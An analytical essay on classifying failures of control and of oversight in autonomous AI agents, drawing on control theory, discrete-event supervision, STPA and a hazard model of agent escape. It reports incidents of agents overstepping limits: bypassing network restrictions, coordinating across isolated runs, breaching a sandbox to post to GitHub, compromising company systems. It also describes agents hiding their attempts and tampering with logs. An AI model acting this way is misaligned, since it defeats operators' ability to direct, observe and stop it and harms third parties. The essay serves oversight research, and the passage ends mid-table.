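# Classifying failures of control and failures of oversight in autonomous AI agents

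## Direction and observation, the two things that can fail

AI agents are AI systems that use tools, such as a mail account, a web browser or a command line, to pursue a task over many steps with little human input between them. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets its task and is answerable for running it. The operator runs the agent through a feedback loop, which means setting a goal, observing what happens, deciding whether the result is acceptable, intervening if it isn't, and observing again. This kind of loop predates AI. In 1948 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described control as using communication and feedback to steer a system's behaviour towards a goal. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues find versions of the same cycle in military doctrine, quality control and company management in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026).

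Thomas Sheridan, who studied people supervising automated machinery, divided the supervisor's work into five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning for the next time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies these functions to a single run of an AI agent. The operator plans and teaches when writing the instructions, monitors and intervenes while the agent works, and learns when inspecting the result. Monitoring and intervening are hard to sustain. In the paper's example, an agent handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each reply would take up the time she hoped to save, while periodically checking overall patterns is too coarse to protect commitments such as keeping unpublished work confidential. People also monitor poorly over long periods,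 because their attention drifts and anomalies become familiar.

An agent's sanctioned scope is the set of actions and targets that its operator's instructions and permissions allow for a task. A failure of control occurs when the agent acts outside this scope, or does not change course or stop when a person orders it to. A failure of oversight occurs when the humans responsible cannot observe the agent's actions, or do not observe them in time to act. Control theory, the mathematics of steering dynamic systems, draws a related distinction between controllability and observability.

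Either failure can occur without the other, which gives four combinations. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to pay suppliers' invoices of up to €500 and to notify her of every payment.

| Combination | What happens in the office | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Directed and seen | The agent pays a €300 invoice, and the manager reads the notice that morning. | None |
| Directed and unseen | The agent pays a €300 invoice, and the notice goes to a mailbox that nobody opens. | Oversight |
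| Undirected and seen | The agent pays a €5,000 invoice, and the manager reads the notice while the bank can still recall the money. | Control |
| Undirected and unseen | The agent pays a €5,000 invoice, and the notice goes to the mailbox that nobody opens. | Control and oversight |

The directed and unseen case is easy to miss because every payment is correct and no supplier complains. An action is directed if it lies within the sanctioned scope, even if the manager did not choose each step. Agents choose their own steps, which is why operators use them.

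That distinction matters when reading accounts of real incidents. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, examines what agents did in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations between May and July of that year. According to the panel, no human directed the individual steps. That alone is not a failure of control, because agents normally work without step-by-step direction. Control failed because the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to be separate, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

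Much of this also went unseen. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exploiting the company's own test infrastructure before they reached Hugging Face. The Hindustan Times dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious internal activity to 19 July. The detection delay, which is the time between an action and a responsible human learning of it, was at least several days here.

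A British case from the same summer went better. Eurasia Review's opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts that agents in a cyber evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, then terminated the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That response time doesn't show how long the agents had been acting before anyone noticed.

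When operators cannot see what an agent is doing, it is also harder for them to assess whether they control it. Nobody orders a halt to an agent that seems to be working normally, so an unobserved run gives no evidence of whether the agent would have obeyed. A stop order can even fail without the operator realising it. The same article describes a hypothetical military logistics system in which an operator suspends the AI's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through another service.

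### Definitions of loss of control

Policy documents usually classify such events as "loss of control", a term that does not distinguish direction from observation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no consensus. They note, among other differences, that some definitions refer to control and others to oversight.

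The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that providers of the most advanced models can use to meet their duties under the EU AI Act, defines loss of control almost entirely in terms of direction. The definition covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not mention observation. The chapter treats failures of observation as contributing to the risk rather than as the risk itself. It names deception as one of the things from which loss of control may emerge, and it includes the capability to evade human oversight in a separate list of sources of systemic risk.

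The UN panel's wording is very similar. The press release for its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), describes a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". But to explain why humans may lose that ability, the panel points to agents that are harder to monitor and better at hiding their activity.

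RAND, an American research organisation, gives oversight a much larger part, that of constraining the AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Scale aside, if an office manager reads the notice of the €5,000 payment, orders the agent to stop, and watches it make three more payments, her oversight has failed by this definition, although she saw everything. So has the oversight of the manager who never opened the mailbox, and the definition does not distinguish the two cases.

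The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) starts from overreach. It describes a hypothetical state in which an AI system diverges so far from authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcomes. An agent that oversteps once and then stops on command would not qualify. The institute proposes seven indicators that this state is approaching, and they mix the two failures. Unauthorised resource acquisition concerns scope, deception concerns what humans can know, and self-preserving behaviour covers both resistance to shutdown and the concealment of errors. The institute also grades the overall situation from level 0 to level 5. Evidence of strategic concealment is one sign of level 4, so a higher level does not show whether agents are overstepping more often or hiding more.

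Such blends may do little harm in planning for a catastrophe, when the urgent question is whether anybody can still end the event. They are less useful for sorting the incidents that agents cause now, because all four describe a lasting inability, or something close to it, whereas many recorded incidents are unauthorised acts that people then contained. Stix and colleagues partly address this by proposing degrees of loss of control, from "deviation", which is relatively easy to contain, through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. They assign events to these degrees by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt, but not by whether anyone could see what the system was doing.

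A US Senate bill, which Stix and colleagues also quote, goes furthest in blending the two kinds of failure, with operating beyond the intended scope and subverting oversight as alternatives in one long list. A declaration that 22 countries adopted in September 2026 is a rare exception. It states that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", as dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports, and so lists insight, which presumably means being able to see what a system does, separately from direction and control.

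### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues object that people argue about losing control without first establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling the sunrise. Under this definition, control depends on whether people achieve their goals, so humans can lose control without any AI gaining it.

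They name four requirements for control, and some control is lost if any of them fails. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. Sensing, decision-making and intervention must form a working loop. The system must have enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs it, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must fit the goals of the whole.

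Sensing is therefore part of control, and losing sight of an agent is one way of losing control of it. The argument for this is strong. A decision-maker can choose the right intervention only with an adequate model of the system being steered, a result that Chin and colleagues take from a 1970 theorem of Roger Conant and Ashby, and that model depends on sensor data. Their example is a truck driver with the sun in his eyes, who may stay in his lane for the next few seconds but is not reliably steering. The manager with the unread mailbox is in much the same position. Her agent has paid only small invoices so far, but if it began to pay large ones, she would not know to correct it. On this account, even an agent that is directed but unobserved involves some loss of control, which is why a clean record that nobody checked offers little reassurance.

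The two failures can still be distinguished. Chin and colleagues list failures of sensing and failures of intervention separately, though they allow that the functions can blur in practice. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering to AI, also has separate entries for a system that appears compliant while acting independently and for a kill switch that never acts or acts for the wrong length of time. Whether "control" means the whole loop or only the directing half is largely a matter of vocabulary, but an incident record needs to treat direction and observation separately.

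A more substantial disagreement concerns goals. Axios reports that a user asked his agent to move him up a gym waiting list, and the agent exploited a flaw in the booking system to cancel a stranger's place. The user got what he asked for, so he was in control if judged by that goal alone, even though the agent had almost certainly exceeded its sanctioned scope. Chin and colleagues could reply that goals form a hierarchy and that the agent's action defeated a higher goal of the user's, such as dealing fairly with other people. That is plausible, but an assessor would have to attribute to him a goal he may never have stated. A test based on scope has the same difficulty to a lesser degree, since he may never have mentioned other people's reservations either.

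### Why oversight has a narrow sense here

In AI research and in European law, "oversight" commonly includes the power to intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes oversight, broadly understood, as supervision by at least one person who typically has authority to influence the system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), real-time oversight includes halting or overriding an output before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report. Some uses of the term also cover work done before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, found four forms of oversight work: giving the agent instructions and limits beforehand, planning the task jointly with it, monitoring it live, and reviewing its work later. Baum and colleagues also count writing rules and escalation conditions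 in advance as oversight.

This broad definition of oversight suits anyone designing a supervisor's job, because a supervisor who can only watch is of limited use, but it makes classification harder. If instructing, watching and stopping all count as oversight, three of the four office cases get the same label, which doesn't distinguish the manager who saw the bad payment at once from the one who saw nothing. Oversight here therefore means only observation, but it keeps one part of the broader meaning, which is that the observation must come in time for someone to act.

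The choice of label has practical consequences, starting with how to fix the failure. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, copies the EU definition of loss of control but treats the remedies separately. For models capable of sabotage, it lists limiting agents' permissions as one measure and automated monitoring of the model's reasoning as another. In the office example, a €500 limit at the bank would have blocked the large payment but left the notices unread, while redirecting the notices would have let the manager see the next large payment without preventing it.

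The label can also affect whether an incident must be reported. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of frontier AI to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control. A permitted run that nobody could observe could count as loss of control, depending on how the statute defines the term.

Liability is the most delicate of the three. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs responsibility for failures they could not realistically have prevented. The broad sense of oversight encourages this, because it treats an agent's overreach as a failure by whoever was monitoring it. If a clerk spots the €5,000 payment and raises the alarm, but the stop button does not work, the clerk has not failed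 to observe anything. Baum and colleagues draw a similar distinction between failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and hold that responsibility lies in a different place for each.

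## Control theory's tests of controllability and observability

Engineers have had separate mathematical tests for controllability, which concerns steering a system, and observability, which concerns inferring its state from measurements, since about 1960, when Rudolf Kalman published the definitions that control theory still uses. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Kalman called the physical object under control the plant. If the plant is an aeroplane, its inputs are the things a pilot can change, such as the control surfaces, and its outputs are the quantities that instruments measure directly, such as altitude and speed. The state is the smallest set of numbers needed, together with the future inputs, to predict the plant's future behaviour.

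For a system that moves in steps, two equations describe all this:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers, u is the input and y is the output. The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, B how the input affects it, and C what the instruments measure. The system is completely controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs brings the state to zero in a finite time (zero stands for wherever the operator wants the system to be). It is completely observable if a finite run of output measurements is enough to determine the state. Controllability requires only that suitable inputs exist, and an operator may have no way of knowing what they are.

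Chen's University of Washington lecture notes, *Controllable and Observable Subspaces*, show that both properties can be tested by finding the rank of a matrix. In a system with n state variables, the inputs over n steps add Bu(n−1) + ABu(n−2) + … + Aⁿ⁻¹Bu(0) to the state, so they can move it only in directions that combine the columns of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B. If the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning n independent columns, those directions cover the whole state space and the system is controllable. More steps add no new directions, because Aⁿ is a combination of the lower powers of A. For observability, the successive outputs without input are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on, so the matrix that stacks C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ must have rank n. If its rank is lower, some nonzero starting state produces zero output forever, and the instruments cannot distinguish it from the zero state.

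### A system that fails both tests

Take a state with two components, and let A = diag(0.9, 1.1), which means that each component simply multiplies by its own number at every step. Let B be the column (1, 0) and C the row (0, 1). Written out, the system is:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 1.1x₂(t)

y(t) = x₂(t)

The matrix [B, AB] has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 0), so its rank is 1. The matrix that stacks C on CA has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 1.1), so its rank is also 1. Each test requires a rank of 2, so the system is neither completely controllable nor completely observable. The input affects only x₁, while the output shows only x₂. If both start at 1 and the operator does nothing, then after ten steps x₁ has shrunk to about 0.35 and x₂ has grown to about 2.6. The operator can watch x₂ grow but cannot stop it.

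Experimenting with the lever would not reveal the problem, because if both components start at zero, the output stays at zero whatever she does with the input. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that, in general, tests that start from rest and compare inputs with outputs identify only the part of a system that is both controllable and observable. In this example that part is empty, so a flat response fits an inert machine just as well as one in which any disturbance to x₂ would grow without limit. Gilbert (1963) similarly noted that unobservable systems have modes (patterns of behaviour that grow or fade at their own rate) that nobody can find by measuring the available outputs.

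Kalman also showed that the state of any linear system splits into four parts: controllable and observable, controllable but unobservable, observable but uncontrollable, and neither. An analyst can choose the coordinates for this split in many ways, but the size of each part is always the same. The parts correspond to the four cases of the office manager and her invoices, and the worked example has one component that is controllable but unobservable and one that is observable but uncontrollable. Kalman gave a physical example, an electrical network containing an inductor and a capacitor in a particular proportion. The voltage the operator applies changes the sum of the magnetic flux and the charge, but the current she measures depends only on their difference.

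An operator often does not need complete controllability, since a mode that dies out by itself may not need steering. Control theorists therefore use two weaker tests. A system is stabilisable if every mode that does not die out is controllable, and detectable if every such mode is observable. In the example, x₂ grows and no input reaches it, so the system is not stabilisable. It is detectable, though, because the unobservable component dies out. If 0.9 and 1.1 are swapped, the system becomes stabilisable but not detectable. The operator could then stop the growth, but the output would not show her that it was happening.

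The rank tests give only a yes or a no, so they can make a system look more controllable than it is in practice. Change B from (1, 0) to (1, 0.001) and the rank of [B, AB] rises to 2, so the original system becomes completely controllable. But real inputs have limits, and if u must stay between −1 and 1, the operator can shift x₂ by at most 0.001 per step, while x₂ adds a tenth of its own value. Above 0.01, x₂ grows whatever the operator does. Kalman noted in his earlier paper that, with inputs limited in this way, an operator can bring a growing mode back only from within a bounded region.

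The timing of discovery therefore matters. If x₂ starts at 0.005, it reaches about 0.0097 after seven steps and 0.0107 after eight. With the same instruments and the same lever, an operator can still reverse the growth if they learn of it at step seven, but not if they learn of it at step eight. This is a good reason to count observation that comes too late as a failure of oversight.

### Controllability for sequences of events

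An agent's run looks more like a list of events, such as opening a file, sending a message or making a payment, than a smoothly changing quantity. In the 1980s Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham built a control theory for systems of this kind, with factories, communication networks and databases in mind. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* describes a system by all the sequences of events it can produce, and ignores how long each event takes. A supervisor watches the sequence and decides, after each event, which events to disable next. It cannot disable some events, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. An agent's permission system works in much the same way, since it can block a tool call but cannot make the agent choose well.

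A slightly more detailed version of the invoice agent can illustrate the theory:

1. The agent opens an invoice, if the manager has released it.
2. It either checks the invoice against the purchase order or skips the check.
3. It pays, unless the bank blocks the payment.
4. An audit program looks for evidence of the check and records the payment as "clean" or "flagged".

The log covers every step except the check. Nobody can disable skipping, because it happens inside the agent's own processing.

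A rule is controllable if a permitted sequence can become forbidden only through events that the supervisor can disable. In symbols, let L be the set of possible sequences, K the set of permitted ones (including their beginnings) and Σᵤ the set of events that nobody can disable. The condition is KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K. The rule "never skip a check" fails this test, but "never pay an unchecked invoice" passes because the bank can block the payment that would break it. In this theory, controllability therefore depends on both the system and the rule, so an operator can sometimes achieve it by writing a different rule.

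Every uncontrollable rule has a largest controllable part. Ramadge and Wonham used this part in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* to decide whether a suitable supervisor exists. It may be too restrictive to be useful. For example, the least restrictive way to guarantee that the invoice agent never skips a check is to release no invoices to it.

### Observability and diagnosability

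So far the supervisor has seen every event. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) recounts how Feng Lin and Wonham dealt in 1988 with the more realistic case, in which the supervisor sees only some events. A rule is observable if two histories that look identical to the supervisor never call for different decisions about the next event. A supervisor with a partial view can exactly enforce a rule if and only if the rule is both controllable and observable. The payment rule is not observable, because the log shows only that the agent opened the invoice, while the bank should allow the payment only if the agent also checked it. Logging the check would solve the problem. Otherwise, the bank can keep to the rule only by blocking every payment, including the correct ones.

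Ramadge and Wonham's survey gives a similar example in which two vehicles share a one-way track with four sections, and no detector registers when a vehicle crosses between two of those sections. The supervisor avoids collisions by holding one vehicle at the station until the other has entered the last section, and it leaves one of the stoplights unused. Poor observation delays the vehicles and restricts their movement, but nobody would notice this from the safety record alone.

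Partial observation also makes the supervisor harder to design. Wonham and colleagues explain that a unique least restrictive solution may not exist, because a supervisor that cannot tell which of two events occurred must account for everything that might follow either one.

Some events can't be observed when they happen but can be inferred from later ones. In the 1990s, Meera Sampath and colleagues, drawing on fault-finding in cars and in heating and ventilation systems, treated a fault as an event that the instruments do not register. A system is diagnosable if, after any fault, a bounded number of further events is always enough to establish that the fault occurred. In the invoice workflow, the fault is a skipped check. The agent then pays, the audit program records "flagged", and the manager can identify the fault two events after it happened. If the audit program compared only the amounts,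 she might never learn that the check was skipped.

The payment rule is therefore unobservable even though breaches of it are diagnosable. Diagnosis comes too late to prevent the payment, but it may come while the bank can still recall the money. The bound is also measured in events rather than hours, so if the audit runs once a month, "two events later" can mean a detection delay of several weeks.

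### From machines to organisations

This mathematics does not cover a manager who is too busy to read the log, or a company that has come to depend on its agent and won't switch it off. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering, uses the feedback loop without the equations. The loop consists of a controller, an actuator that carries commands, a controlled process and a sensor that reports back. People can fill any of these positions, and one loop can control another, as when managers control operators and regulators control companies. The controller relies on a process model, which for a human is her understanding of how the process works.

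An STPA analyst first lists the losses she wants to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the control structure. Next she looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that are missing when the process needs them, given when they should not be, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time. Finally she works out scenarios that could explain each one. If the manager's order to block a payment comes too late, for example, the log may have a gap, or the manager may wrongly believe that the agent always checks. The method also catches accidents in which every component works as designed, which a search for broken parts would miss.

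*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies this to a loop with a human controller and a process that contains an AI system. Its main result is a catalogue of causes for each part of the loop. The right-hand column below restates these causes as failures of control and oversight.

| Part of the loop | Causes in the catalogue | Relation to the two failures |
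|---|---|---|
| Controller's decisions | Safety limits are missing, or people relax them after a quiet period; the organisation depends on the AI too much to stop it; people react too slowly | Can lead to either, but the agent and the records may both be working |
| Controller's process model | The AI behaves well in tests and differently in use; people misjudge its capabilities | People may see the actions and misunderstand them |
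| Controlled process | The AI follows only the commands that suit its goals | Control |
| Actuator | The AI rejects a genuine command as an impostor's | Control |
| Sensor | Feedback is missing, late or false | Oversight |

Eleven of the 16 scenarios in the study's main text concern the controller, meaning the people in charge. The researchers derived the list by reasoning rather than by counting incidents, so these figures don't measure how often each scenario occurs, but they show how much a two-way classification can leave out. For example, an operator might see an agent overstep and have a working stop button, but choose not to press it for commercial reasons. The overstepping is a failure of control, but there is no failure of oversight in the narrow sense, so the operator's inaction needs a separate explanation.

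An AI that understands the system better than its controller does might refuse a command because obeying would create a hazard. This is still a failure of control, since the agent did not do as it was told, even if people are later glad it refused.

There is little evidence that the catalogue works. The team tried it on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency whose AI agent scans chats for bomb threats, and found it easy to use and many of its entries relevant. But they were testing their own catalogue, and they did not compare it with one based on another method. The catalogue also leaves out interactions among agents, which limits its use for events like those at OpenAI in 2026, where agents communicated across separate runs.

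### Applying the tests to language-model agents

Nobody can calculate a rank for an invoice agent, because the linear tests require the matrices A, B and C, and operators have no equations that supply them for a language model at work. A developer can compute each step of the model from its weights, but those computations are not expressed in terms of payments and permissions, and they leave out the websites, people and other programs that the agent encounters. Kalman called the assumptions behind his linear models "very restrictive".

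The theory of discrete events fits better, because tool calls are events and permissions disable them, but it assumes that somebody has listed every event in advance. An agent with a command line can write a program that does something unlisted, and a log entry such as "ran script" looks the same for a harmless script and a damaging one. Scale is another obstacle. Wonham and colleagues point out that ten machines with five states each have about ten million joint states. An operator can still use the theory to ask which actions she can block and which different histories would leave her with the same log.

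Another difference, which is harder to get around, is that C is given in Kalman's equations and the plant cannot tamper with it. An agent with access to its own logs can alter what its operator sees, so observability depends partly on what the agent does. The STPA study includes an AI that manipulates the feedback channel.

### Whether the two failures are independent

Controllability and observability are independent properties of a linear system. The test for controllability uses A and B, and the test for observability uses A and C, so replacing the sensors cannot change whether the system is controllable. Chen gives a two-component system that is always controllable and whose output is c₁x₁ + x₂, where the sensor's designer chooses c₁. The system is observable unless c₁ is 1 or 2. Choosing either of those values leaves the system and its inputs unchanged, but part of the system's behaviour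 no longer shows in the output.

In practice, controlling a system usually requires observing it. Kalman held that control requires the ability to measure a plant's behaviour as well as the ability to change its inputs. In the worked example, an operator who knows that x₁ is 1 can bring it to zero in one step with an input of −0.9. If she doesn't know x₁, she can only guess which input to use. Similarly, a supervisor of discrete events can enforce a rule exactly only if both controllability and observability hold. This supports Chin and colleagues in treating sensing as part of control, at least where control means steering towards a goal.

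Control does not always depend on observation. Stopping an agent, unlike steering it, takes the same command whatever the agent is doing. An operator can revoke all of an agent's credentials without reading its log, or set them to expire every evening so that the agent loses its access whether or not anyone is watching. This is a crude form of control. Wonham and colleagues note that disabling every controllable event is often a trivial way to satisfy a specification, which is why theorists look for the least restrictive supervisor instead.

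However, a shutdown affects only what the operator can disable. In the numerical example, setting the input to zero has no effect on x₂, which keeps growing. Similarly, revoking a credential does not bring back payments that have already left the account. Stopping at the wrong moment can also do harm, for instance when an agent has paid only half of a company's salaries.

Control can affect observation in turn. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, warned that engineers often design the controller and the diagnostic system separately, and that this can significantly affect whether faults are diagnosable. The same problem arises in the invoice workflow if the manager responds to a skipped check by having the bank block all payments. The audit program then has no payments to examine, so later skipped checks go undiagnosed. The block keeps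 the rule from being broken but removes her only means of learning how the agent behaves.

Neither failure implies the other, but across a large set of incidents, failures of control and failures of oversight will probably occur together more often than by chance. Poor observation makes an agent harder to steer, and an agent outside its operator's direction may be able to interfere with the log. A high rate of joint failures would not show that the two categories are the same.

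## How to tell whether an agent went beyond its direction

To decide whether an agent went beyond its direction, an assessor has to find out what the operator allowed, what the agent tried to do, what it changed, and whether it obeyed any order to stop. The first is often the hardest to establish, because few operators write down everything they allow.

### Fixing the sanctioned scope

The evidence comes from the operator's instructions, the agent's technical permissions and the evident purpose of the task, and these often conflict. The office manager told her agent to pay no more than €500, but its bank login may allow payments of any size. A €5,000 payment is then technically possible but forbidden. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at the Chinese technology company Tencent, distinguishes the actions an agent can execute from those its operator has authorised.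 It defines an action as unsafe if the agent can execute it without authorisation.

Explicit instructions should take precedence over technical permissions, since a missing block may only mean that nobody thought to add one. An existing block is better evidence of the agent's scope. If the manager never mentioned an amount but the bank refuses payments above €500, an agent that splits a €5,000 invoice into ten payments has very probably exceeded its scope.

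If the instructions don't cover an action, it should be judged by the purpose of the task. Asking an agent for a better place on a gym's waiting list, for example, doesn't ordinarily give it permission to cancel a stranger's place. An explicit limit should hold even when breaking it would serve the task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment it worked in, so that it could submit code publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Publishing there may have suited the task, but the model's instructions were to post results only to Slack.

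An operator can also permit every step an agent takes without permitting the result. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that users authorise tasks and permission systems check single operations, but the harm lies in the outcome. At Amazon, a coding tool decided to delete and recreate a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Engineers had authorised the tool to help with coding, but nobody had authorised it to decide that this was the right repair. An assessor should therefore compare both the end state and each step with what the operator asked for.

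Huang argues that an instruction without a formally specified outcome grants a licence rather than defining a task. This seems too strong, because taken literally it would mean that an agent with an open-ended task could hardly ever exceed its direction. Employers often give open-ended instructions, and courts still decide when an employee has gone beyond the job.

Only the operator can change the scope. An instruction still applies if the agent loses it from its memory. If the operator orders a halt, actions that were in scope a minute earlier no longer are. Sometimes outsiders cannot establish the scope, and the honest entry is then "unknown". The institute asks developers for the wording of their evaluation prompts because, without it, nobody can tell whether a result reflects the model's behaviour or badly specified limits.

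### Attempts, effects and stop orders

If the invoice agent orders a €5,000 payment and the bank refuses it, the agent has made an out-of-scope attempt without an out-of-scope effect. Ying and colleagues would not count this as loss of control, because they require an observable change that no safeguard interrupted. An advantage of this requirement is that a program can check it using the environment's records.

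Counting only effects can miss many failures of control. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, cites an experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley in which agents running on one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. Counting only effects would leave out half of the runs with an attempt. An attempt is itself an act outside the scope, so it is a failure of control even when a barrier stops it. The record should still list attempts separately from effects, because only effects change anything for other people.

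For a stop order, the assessor asks whether anyone gave one, whether it reached the agent, and whether the agent stopped in time. If the order was lost on the way, control has still failed because the operator couldn't stop the agent, but the channel needs repair rather than the model. An opinion article in Eurasia Review judges "in time" by comparing the length of the whole response, from detecting the problem to confirming that the order worked, with the time left before unacceptable harm. Where the records are too poor to tell, the article calls control "unverified" and recommends reducing the agent's permissions in proportion to the doubt.

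### How the risk of escape accumulates

Agents usually get more than one try. Bouke, a researcher at Multimedia University in Malaysia, models a run as a series of attempts up to a fixed budget, K. The run ends early if the agent completes the task within its scope, stops safely (by declaring the task impossible or handing it to a human), or escapes, meaning it produces an out-of-scope effect. Otherwise the run continues, so an agent can try again after an out-of-scope attempt is blocked.

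Each ending has a hazard, which is the probability that it happens at a given attempt if the run is still going. The hazards are s for completion, g for safe stopping and e for escape, and a monitor that can terminate runs adds a fourth, d. The escape hazard is a product:

e = a × b

The chance that the agent attempts something out of scope is a, and the chance that the attempt succeeds in its environment is b. Suppose one invoice agent tries to overpay 50% of the time, at a bank that blocks 98% of such payments, and another tries 1% of the time, at a bank that blocks none. Both have an escape hazard (a × b) of 0.01. The first needs better instructions or training, which mainly lower a, and the second needs tighter permissions, which mainly lower b. Bouke warns that the split does not cleanly separate the agent's contribution from the environment's, because a blocked agent may change what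 it tries next.

If the hazards stay constant and add up to h, the chance that the agent has escaped within K attempts is:

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

The term (1 − h)ᴷ is the chance that the run is still going after K attempts, so the bracketed expression is the chance that it has ended. The fraction e/h is the share of ended runs that end in an escape.

With ten attempts, no safe stopping and no monitor, an agent whose e and s are both 0.01 has an h of 0.02 and a chance of escape of 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 0.091 (Bouke prints 0.092). For an agent whose e and s are both 0.10, the chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 0.446. A benchmark that allows ten attempts would therefore make the second agent look almost five times as dangerous, but with unlimited attempts each agent would escape in half of its runs. An escape rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many attempts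 the agent was allowed.

The formula also shows why impossible tasks are dangerous. If the agent cannot complete the task within its scope, s is zero, and if it never stops and nobody terminates it, it is certain to escape eventually. With e at 0.01, the chance that it has escaped is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. If the same agent has a 4% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, its total chance of escaping never exceeds 20%.

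An operator can also use the calculation to find how many attempts to allow. To keep the risk of escape within 5%, the operator can allow five attempts if e and s are both 0.01, and none if both are 0.10. These limits hold only if the hazards stay constant. The hazards may change, for example if an agent knows it is running out of attempts.

### What published reports leave out

Bouke then checked whether published reports contain the numbers needed for the model. The audit covered 22 incidents and 102 evaluations of agents, all published between January 2025 and September 2026. Each incident needed a primary source, such as the developer's own report. One auditor extracted the answers, and a second coded all the incidents and a sample of 30 evaluations without seeing the first auditor's answers. A third pass settled the answers for 50 evaluations.

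In 20 of the 22 incidents the agent produced an out-of-scope effect, and the other two were experiments that confined the effects to a sandbox. In 19 incidents, an environment that should have been isolated had an open internet connection. Thirteen reports state that the agent carried on rather than stopping, and five do not mention stopping. In six incidents the agent could not complete its task within its scope, and in nine it is unclear from the report whether it could. Using OpenAI's figures for the Hugging Face incident, Bouke calculated that a task no model had ever solved was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the agents' improvised message board.

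The figure "20 of 22" can't be used as an estimate of b, because incidents tend to become public when something escaped, and the reports seldom count the attempts that a barrier stopped. Bouke accepts that neither a nor b can be estimated from the incident record. Only one of the 22 incidents happened in deployment, so the audit also provides little evidence about ordinary use.

The 102 evaluations had similar gaps. Although 87 recorded an out-of-scope effect or a breach of the task's specification, and 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, only 20 did both. Only 23 at least partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and 79 did not separate running out of budget from failing. None released everything the full model requires.

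These counts also have weaknesses. The two coders agreed on whether the task was feasible in only 55% of incidents, mostly because one inferred an answer where the other put "unknown". They agreed on safe stopping in 77%. Bouke also chose the questions to suit his own model, so a poor result partly reflects how far an evaluation's aims differ from his. The missing records of blocked attempts matter under any model, though, because without them nobody can tell whether an agent behaved well or was stopped by safeguards. Agents that conceal their attempts make these records even less complete.

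### An experiment on forgotten limits

Ying and colleagues tested one way an agent can leave its scope while pursuing a legitimate task. On long tasks, an agent's history outgrows its model's context, the text the model can take in at once, so software replaces the older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary can easily keep the goal but omit the limits on what the agent may do.

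The researchers ran five models through simulated office and computing tasks. The agent could finish every task by permitted means. The researchers varied whether the summary kept the operator's limits, whether an unauthorised action was available, and how urgent the task was. The operator's policy was the same in every run. Each row below covers 300 runs.

| Limits in the agent's context | Unauthorised action available | Runs with an out-of-scope effect |
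|---|---|---|
| Kept | No | 0% |
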